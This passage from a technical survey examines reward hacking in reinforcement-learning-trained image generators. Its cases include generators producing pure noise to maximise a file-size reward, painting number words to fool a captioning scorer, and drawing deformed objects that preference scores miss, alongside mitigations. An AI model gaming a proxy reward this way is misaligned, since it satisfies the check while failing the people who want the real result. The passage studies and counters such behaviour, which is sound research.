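An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two cases, because the picker judges about 92% of single images correctly for the easier prompt and 90% for the harder one. The cases differ in how often the base model produces a correct image. A pass multiplies the odds that an image is correct by 95/10, or 9.5. Drawing more images makes a pass more likely but doesn't change this factor, so the share of correct images levels off at 80% for the easier prompt and 16% for the harder one. A perfect picker with 64 images would succeed on 73% of the harder prompts. To reach 80% on them, however many images are drawn, the picker would have to pass no more than about one in 200 wrong images.

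Training on the same pass-or-fail reward has the same upper limit at the KL-penalised optimum. A given error rate in the score does the most harm on prompts that the base model usually gets wrong, which are also the prompts people most want to improve.

### Noise and rare errors

Most rewards are graded, and the mildest error in a graded score is random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, an output that scores s above the average should have a true quality above the average by

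s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, a lead of 2 in the score means an expected lead of 1.6 in quality. When the two variances are equal, it means a lead of 1. Noise therefore wastes more of the optimiser's effort when the candidates are nearly equal in quality, as they often are when one generator draws them all from the same prompt.

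Under this model, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the highest-scoring images must be worse than those scoring slightly lower, and a few rare errors are enough to cause this. Suppose one image in 1,000 has some odd feature that earns it the top score although the image is wrong. A test on 500 images would probably contain no such image. The picker would choose one whenever it appeared among the candidates, which would happen 1.6% of the time with best-of-16, 23% with best-of-256 and 98% with best-of-4,096.

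Training can also amplify such images. If the odd feature raises the reward by 1, a KL penalty with β = 0.2 increases the share of these images from 0.1% to 13%, and β = 0.1 increases it to 96%. The share of correct images rises by the same amount for a prompt that the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts, because the optimiser cannot distinguish a rare success from a rare mistake with the same reward.

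The odd features are also likely to occur where the score is least reliable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. For such outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. They attribute the problem to compression, because a single number has to represent many separate requirements and very different outputs can receive the same number. For example, a preference score trained on ordinary pictures may increase with the vividness of the colours, even when they become too vivid for people to like, because its training data contained no such pictures.

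### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. They use "over-optimisation" to mean optimising a proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. Measuring it with people would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 preference labels. They used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They could check both the gold score and the proxy score at every stage.

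The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.3, for example, the gold score would peak at 2.8 nats, or about 43 candidates, and return to its starting value at 11 nats, or about 180,000 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

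Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

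The experiments also compared two sizes of language model. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy any sooner in this test.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to change the gold score by the same amount, so a KL limit that is safe for best-of-N cannot simply be applied to a trained model. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was measured against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

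Direct preference methods, which train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

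### Adding the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for the largest possible gain. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns from M comparisons. If p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence allowed, the average gain in true reward is at most

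σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits, the first of which comes from the KL divergence, K. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + t·σ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, so its gain is at most 1.92 standard deviations. For a bell curve, the actual average gain is 1.77 standard deviations.

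The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. About 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, so the gain cannot exceed that from picking the best of that many random draws. This limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL allowance should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller allowance leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

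They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. When the labels always matched the gold model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

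These percentages make the exact shape look more certain than it is. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted about as well. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and instead of training a language model against the proxies, they either selected among existing answers or reweighted them as a KL penalty would.

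### Evidence from image generators

The measurements for image generators are rougher. The closest to Gao and colleagues' curves come from Black and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward for a comparison with DPOK and tracked a second score, the LAION aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop significantly within 25,000 reward queries, though the images were still of high quality at 20,000. Black and colleagues describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

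This curve covers four prompts, and the second score is also a proxy, one that does not use the prompt. Its fall suggests that the pictures became less attractive, but it cannot show whether they still contained four wolves. The horizontal axis also measures the number of reward queries instead of the KL divergence. The Janus-Pro experiments described below have similar limits, with more scores but no gold standard. The language-model formulas are a reasonable guide to the shape of the curve for images, a rise followed by a fall, but they don't give the point at which to stop optimising an image generator.

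### Noise, painted numbers and cartoons

Some failures are obvious without checking a second score. When Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a generator to produce images with large JPEG files, it first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which are hard to compress. Eventually the animals in the images disappeared and only noise remained. The reward measured file size correctly, since noise does produce large files, but it omitted everything else that people want from a picture of an animal.

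When the reward was based on LLaVA's descriptions, prompts that named a number of animals exposed an error in the scorer. The generator learned to paint something like the number word into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. The word did not have to be spelt correctly, and one image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack, because the model being attacked treats writing in an image as evidence of what the image shows. A reward that only counted detected turtles would not have been vulnerable to this trick, but it would have had other weaknesses.

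DDPO's unrequested drift towards cartoons is harder to classify. Black and colleagues suggested two explanations, the generator's training data and a bias in LLaVA, but tested neither. The drift would be an exploit of the reward only if the bias in LLaVA caused it. Comparing the rewards for a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene could help settle this.

Under the aesthetic reward, DDPO made a similar change, turning lifelike pictures of animals into artistic drawings. The source is clearer here because the LAION predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings in which the best-rated images were mostly artwork. The drawings fit a real pattern in those ratings, but they would not satisfy someone who wanted a better photograph of a wolf.

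For all of DDPO's sample images, Black and colleagues looked through each method's saved versions of the generator by hand and used the last one from before the images began to deteriorate. A user relying on the reward alone would have kept training.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues' study, from January 2026, compares the effects of different rewards on the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which produces images token by token, so these failures are not specific to diffusion models. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four reward settings:

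- HPSv2, the preference score
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Eight scores were tracked during training. HPSv2, PickScore, the LAION predictor and DeQA (a VLM-based measure of image quality) mainly reflect how good a picture looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure agreement with the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both.

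Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPSv2 raised preference and aesthetic scores but worsened composition and agreement with the prompt, and around step 1,200 the scores in this run began to collapse. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the score being trained on rose steadily, but preference, aesthetic and quality scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any setting. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains, but HPSv2 dominated it.

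Training on HPSv2 produced vibrant backgrounds and colours so saturated that the scenes looked unreal, and training on the combined reward did not fix this. The generators trained on Grounding DINO or ORM drew bare scenes with the requested objects in the centre. A detector can easily recognise objects in such scenes, and neither reward is higher for a more detailed setting.

Deformed objects appeared in all four settings. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. A detector only has to recognise a racket, so a bent one can get the full score, and better colours can offset the bend in a preference score.

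The full results of their test on 202 pairs of intact and deformed images support this explanation. They cover all the rewards used in training, as well as MANIQA, another measure of image quality. In the last column, each tie counts as half a success.

| Score | Intact image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 67.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65.3% |
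| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58.2% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56.2% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA did worse than chance, so they tended to prefer the deformed picture. DeQA and MANIQA are designed to measure image quality, but they may respond more to sharpness and noise than to whether a person has the right number of arms.

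The scores have two different weaknesses that the accuracy figures don't show. Grounding DINO and ORM gave the two images equal scores in about 70% of pairs, and were right about three times in four when their scores differed. They seldom reward or penalise a deformity, so training on them does little to prevent it. HPSv2 never tied, and it gave the wrong image a higher score in nearly half of the pairs. For "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", it gave the intact picture 0.329 and the deformed one 0.336, while Grounding DINO and ORM each scored the two equally. GRPO's normalisation could make this 0.007 lead count for a lot if the other images scored about the same.

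The results on WISE, the benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, complicate this account. Hong and colleagues tested Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to rate each trained generator on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
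| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Every reward improved the smaller model on all three measures, despite the saturated colours and deformed objects. On the larger model, HPSv2 raised the aesthetic rating but lowered both consistency and realism, which fits the definition of reward hacking much better. The larger model was better to begin with, so it had less to gain from a flawed reward. Gao and colleagues' larger language model also gained less than their smaller one from the same proxy.

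The falling scores during training are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. A drop in DeQA under a detector reward shows that one proxy gets worse when the model is trained on another, and DeQA did no better than chance on the deformed images. The visible defects and the larger model's results on WISE are better evidence of real harm. Hong and colleagues responded by training an additional reward that penalises deformities.

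### Why maximisation favours one kind of image

A generator can also lose variety even when every image it draws is correct. In this failure, called mode collapse, different noise or different prompts produce nearly the same picture. Korbak and colleagues' result implies that maximising the reward alone tends to cause mode collapse even when the reward is perfect.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary theory. They divide a generator's images for one prompt into kinds, such as different compositions or styles. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the images and earns an average reward r_k, training changes its share at the rate

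dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − average reward of all images)

Kinds of image with above-average rewards become more common, and the rest become rarer. As the higher-reward kinds spread, the average reward rises until even the second-best kind falls below it, and only the kind with the highest reward remains.

The lead in score can be very small. Suppose the base model draws three red cups correctly in every image, from above in 80% of them and from the side in 20%, and the score is 0.1 higher for the side view. The ratio of side views to views from above then grows by a factor of exp(0.1·t). Side views make up 40% of the images at t = 10, 97% at t = 50 and almost all of them at t = 100. This can happen even if people have little or no preference for side views, since an accidental bias in the scorer has the same effect.

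Solving the equation gives each kind a share proportional to its starting share times exp(r_k·t). This is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t, so in this simplified model, training for longer without a KL penalty is like using a weaker penalty. Real training follows the equation only approximately. For example, GRPO can remove the lower-reward kind faster than the equation predicts, because it enlarges small differences in reward.

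Most of the variety disappears early in denoising. Liu, Huang and colleagues made sets of images that shared their first denoising steps and then diverged. Sharing the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total loss of variety. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result by starting each image with a trained generator and finishing it with the base model. Changes to the noisiest steps had the largest effect on the finished picture.

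Barceló and colleagues demonstrated the collapse by training a generator of faces with DDPO, which raised the average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58. They then drew 1,000 faces from the original generator and 1,000 from the trained one, using the same random seed, and mapped them by their CLIP features. The trained generator's faces clustered tightly around the highest-scoring face from the original generator.

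### Measuring lost variety

A generator has variety within a prompt if different noise gives different pictures of the same request, and variety across prompts if different requests give suitably different pictures. Losing variety across prompts is also a failure of text alignment, because a generator that draws the same young face for an elderly man and a middle-aged woman does not follow the prompts.

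Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, called DivGenBench, to measure such losses. It has 800 prompts for each of four aspects:

- Faces. The prompts specify people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between all pairs, so lower means more varied.
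- Art styles. The prompts name 27 styles. For every generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large collection and estimates how much of the collection the generator would eventually match. It then divides this by the same estimate for real paintings.
- Layouts. The prompts specify two to five objects of one kind, and the measure compares several images for the same prompt.
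- Tone. The prompts ask for pictures such as dim, pale or high-contrast ones. The measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

Only the layout measure compares images generated from the same prompt. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and a program pairs the boxes in two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The program adds the overlaps, divides by the number of objects in the image that has more, averages over pairs of images and subtracts the result from one. If two images each show two tennis rackets and the paired boxes overlap by 0.8 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.7 and the dispersion is 0.3.

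Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, a closely related method. The reward was HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2), either alone or with CLIP similarity added. The table also gives their GenEval results.

| Training | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Tonal variation | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
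| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.581 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367, but the generator lost about three quarters of the base model's style coverage and more than half of its tonal variation. GenEval scores fell by about 14 points under both methods, so the trained generators also became worse at drawing the requested objects. Adding CLIP to the reward restored the variety of faces to at least the base model's level, but styles, layouts and tones remained less varied than before training.

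Twenty human evaluators also noticed the difference when they compared images from five generators and chose the one that best reflected the variety requested. The generators included the base model and one trained with a method that Chen and colleagues designed to preserve variety. For tone, the evaluators chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the base model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The settings for Flow-GRPO came from a configuration for PickScore, so a version tuned for HPSv2.1 might have lost less variety.

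Measures of variety can mislead when accuracy also changes. If one image shows two rackets and another shows five, three boxes have no match and the layout measure records more dispersion. A generator that miscounts at random would therefore seem more varied than one that always draws the right number, so any gain in dispersion should be checked against the object counts.

Liu, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty. They measured variety mainly with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. The average DreamSim distance between images was 0.128 after training on PickScore and 0.163 after training on HPSv3. The training curves show the distance falling, but the paper's main results do not include the base model's distance, so they do not show what percentage was lost.

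They also calculated FID, a statistical distance between two collections of images, to compare the trained generator's output with the base model's. It was 56 for PickScore and 34 for HPSv3, so the PickScore generator, which was also less varied, had moved further from the base model. FID alone can't show a loss of variety, because it can also rise when a generator improves, for example by correctly drawing three cups where the base model drew four.

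## Methods that limit reward hacking

Some methods reduce reward hacking by limiting how far the generated images can move from the base model's. Others correct the reward or change how much each image's reward affects the model's weights. Most of these methods require extra computation or result in a lower reward.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

A developer can penalise distance from the base model or stop training before the images deteriorate. Black and colleagues trained without a penalty and decided by eye when to stop. They thought the two methods might be equivalent, citing Gao and colleagues, who found that in language models a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model.

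In the simplified equation for how training changes the shares of different images, stopping after time t gives the same result as a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Real training can behave differently because one set of weights produces every image, so an update that corrects the number of cups may also damage textures or colours. A KL penalty discourages this damage even when the reward only measures counting.

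Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. They set β to 0.04 for GenEval and written text and to 0.01 for PickScore, and measured image quality on DrawBench prompts. DeQA responds mainly to distortion and damaged texture.

| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
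| None (base model) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Written text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Written text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

Both generators trained on GenEval reached 0.95 on it, but only the one trained with the penalty kept its image quality, with a DeQA score of 4.01. Without the penalty, DeQA fell to 2.77 and ImageReward halved, which is strong evidence of damage. DeQA did no better than chance on deformed objects, however, so a score of 4.01 does not rule out extra limbs.

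When PickScore was the reward, training without the penalty did not lower quality, probably because PickScore overlaps with the scores used to measure quality. Instead, the generator lost variety, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues show this loss with example images but do not measure it.

The final scores alone do not show whether early stopping would have worked as well, because the generator without the penalty might have produced better images when it first reached 0.95 than at the end of training. Liu and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because it allows the same high reward with better images, after longer training. Gao and colleagues' result may still hold for language models, where both the proxy and the true score were based on the whole answer. GenEval's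 reward does not measure most of the picture, which leaves more room for damage that does not lower the reward.

The penalty slows early training, and each step needs an extra prediction from the base model. Chen and colleagues also criticise it for needing a coefficient that developers must tune by trial and error. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some reward hacking remained on certain prompts. The penalty mainly prevents changes that bring no reward, so some hacking is to be expected when a wrong image gets a high score.

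### Constraining a search over noise

A search over noise leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still find strange images that score well. Tang and colleagues' direct noise optimisation (DNO) penalises unlikely noise. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that this is not enough, because even a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method penalises the change in the images themselves. With z_0 for the original noise and z for the optimised noise, it aims to maximise

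r(x) − β·KL(images from z, images from z_0)

The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so each starting noise leads to a distribution of images. The KL divergence between two such distributions is too hard to compute, and MIRA replaces it with

Σ_t σ_t²·(‖s_t(z_0)‖² − ‖s_t(z)‖²)

Here s_t is the network's estimate of the direction of change that would make the noisy image at step t more probable, and σ_t² is the variance of the noise at that step. Unlike a KL divergence, this substitute can be negative, so minimising it does not simply keep the two sets of images close. Zhai and colleagues leave to future work the question of how closely it tracks the true divergence.

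When the reward favored dark pictures, DNO produced an almost black image that omitted the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA darkened the scene and kept the cat. MIRA also stayed closer to the base model's ordinary images. Its statistical distance from 900 of them was 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO.

MIRA had lower aesthetic scores than DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 100 participants preferred its images in 80.3% of comparisons. On the larger generator SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, they preferred MIRA's images in only 55.8%. MIRA won 63.4% of comparisons against ReNO, another noise search, on the one-step generator SDXL-Turbo.

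Best-of-N was a stronger baseline. With equal running time and the aesthetic reward, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to best-of-50's for 24 of 45 prompts, which is no better than chance. Best-of-N never moves far from the base model, so it needs the constraint less. MIRA won about 80% of the comparisons when the reward was for darkness or brightness, where random draws rarely produce good candidates.

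The standard version of MIRA needs the reward's gradient. A second version, MIRA-DPO, only needs the reward to rank two images, although it still uses gradients from the generator. The main paper tests MIRA-DPO on one black-box reward, a reward for smaller JPEG files. In two examples, it kept a blue pig and a yellow rabbit recognisable, while DNO's images became nearly blank. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the method works with a reward for counts or positions.

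### Drift away from realistic images

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation of reward hacking. Random pixel values almost never look like a picture, so realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. They treat this part as a curved surface, or manifold, and argue that training on a reward can push the generator's images off it.

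A training step changes the image that the generator produces from a given noise sample. The image may move along the surface of realistic images, perpendicular to it, or both. Han and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step with any perpendicular component takes the image off the surface. Their proof covers any training loss but does not establish how often such steps occur. The surface is also an idealisation. A smooth flow spreads Gaussian noise over the whole space, so no image is impossible for the base model. A more accurate description is a region that contains nearly all of the base model's probability.

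FlowDPO is a version of direct preference optimisation for flow models. It trains the network to predict velocities more accurately for the preferred image in each pair and less accurately for the rejected one. Reducing accuracy on the rejected image pushes the generator away from that image without giving it a realistic image to move towards.

Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor to the preferred image. Write e for the squared error in predicting the preferred image's velocity. Let d_w and d_l be the changes in error since the start of training for the preferred and rejected images. The version used in the experiments minimises

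τ·log(1 + exp((d_w − d_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)²·e/τ))

The first exponential compares the two images, as in FlowDPO. The second is the anchor, which has the most weight near t = 0, where the image is almost finished. When the temperature τ is small, the loss is roughly the larger of d_w − d_l and (1 − t)²·e, or zero if both are negative. The network then cannot make up for a large error on the preferred image by making a larger error on the rejected one.

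A small experiment used a curved surface in three dimensions, with points on two bumps preferred to points in a dip. In the table, a sample counts as on the surface if it is within 0.15 of the surface vertically. All four methods were trained for 10,000 steps, with β = 1 for the methods that use it.

| Method | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% |
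| Training on preferred samples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% |

FlowDPO moved its samples to the right region but entirely off the surface. The KL-style penalty, which keeps velocities close to the original ones, prevented most of the drift but also much of the improvement. Training only on preferred samples did almost as well as ThermoDPO, and ten times as many steps raised its on-surface share to 96.5%.

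For the main test, the researchers generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They ranked the images by how accurately text-recognition software could read the requested words, and kept one preferred and one rejected image per prompt. Choosing pairs this way doesn't require a gradient from the reward.

| Training | Written text | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
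|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

Han and colleagues report the largest average gain for ThermoDPO, 16.0% compared with 13.1% for training on preferred images only. But that average includes text accuracy, which was the training reward. On the other three scores, the simpler method gained 9.0% on average and ThermoDPO 5.5%. ThermoDPO is therefore a compromise, with more accurate text than the simpler method and less damage to the other scores than FlowDPO. Results were similar on FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, where ThermoDPO raised text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.72 and HPSv3 from 9.07 to 9.54, while FlowDPO raised text accuracy to 0.83 but lowered HPSv3 to 7.88.

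The human study adds little. One of the paper's authors compared images for 30 prompts and generally preferred ThermoDPO's visual quality.

The paper calls drift a root cause of reward hacking, and drift does explain why a reward for text can ruin the rest of the picture. But other failures can occur while the pictures stay on the manifold. A detector can mistake a bowl for a third cup in a realistic picture, and a generator can draw the same realistic face every time.

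### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards helps most when they make different mistakes. On the harder prompt in the earlier example, which the base model gets right 2% of the time, only 16% of the images that pass the picker are correct. Requiring images to also pass a second picker with the same error rates raises this to 65% if the two pickers make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 16% if they always make the same mistakes.

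Image rewards share some flaws, such as the deformed objects that Hong and colleagues found under every reward they tested. In a weighted sum, a large gain on one reward can also offset a loss on another, which may be why HPSv2 dominated its combination with Grounding DINO.

Ba and colleagues use Pareto dominance to try to improve on a fixed sum of rewards. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose three images have alignment and beauty scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other. The first two form the Pareto front, the set of images that no other image dominates.

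PG-OT generates 50 images per prompt before training and finds the front for each prompt. During training, it moves dominated images towards the scores on the front. It uses optimal transport to match images with targets so that the total squared distance between their scores is small. The targets differ between prompts, so images are not pushed towards scores that their prompt can reach only through errors in the reward. A fourth image with scores of (0.1, 1.5) would have the highest equal-weight sum, but it would not be a target for the third image because the fourth image has worse alignment.

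The front still depends on the accuracy of the rewards. The image with the highest score on any single reward is normally on the front, even if that score is wrong. PG-OT therefore also has GPT-4o look for early signs of reward hacking, drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint. In a test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with experts 90.5% of the time. During training, GPT-4o removed CLIP and HPS from the original four rewards, leaving the alignment score ICT and the preference score HP.

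Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo trained with PG-OT beat the original generator on all four rewards at once for 17.1% of prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best of four fixed weightings and 13.7% for training on HP alone. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, considering both fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator 76% of the time, to a fixed sum 80% of the time and to HP alone 61% of the time. Since PG-OT's lead over the fixed sum was no smaller than its lead over the original, training on the fixed sum probably did little to improve the images in the annotators' view. The smaller lead over HP alone suggests that much of the benefit came from using a better reward.

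There is less evidence that PG-OT improves text alignment. CLIP similarity rose for only 44% of prompts, although the average increased slightly. PG-OT adds little computation, with two hours of preparation (about 12% of the training time) and 3% more time per step. But it passes gradients from the rewards into the generator, so it does not work with black-box rewards in its current form. Comparing images by dominance requires only their scores, so a policy-gradient method could use the same comparison.

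### A reward for visible defects

If the existing rewards all miss the same error, a developer can add one that detects it. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 generated images, some with visible defects and some without. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about defects, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

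An automatic procedure improves the question given to the VLM without changing the VLM's weights. It starts with a question about whether the image contains any unrealistic artefacts. In each round, it collects images that the VLM classified wrongly, has a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. One resulting question directs the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, but to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal content.

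ArtifactReward scored the artifact-free image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%. The best existing reward, ImageReward, reached 68%. The 80% would overstate accuracy on new images if the examples used to tune the question came from these test pairs.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of their training settings for Janus-Pro. They also tested T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines four rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE before and after adding ArtifactReward.

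| Original reward | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

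Realism improved in all ten cases, but the aesthetic rating fell in seven, including every case where the reward included HPSv2. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour, which is consistent with the over-saturated pictures HPSv2 had produced. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPSv2, the addition more than reversed the earlier loss of realism.

Consistency with the prompt hardly changed, rising by at most 0.03 and falling very slightly in one case. ArtifactReward does not use the prompt, so it cannot directly reward the right number of cups. It is another proxy, so a generator trained on it for long enough may produce defects that the VLM misses.

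### Changing how rewards affect the weights

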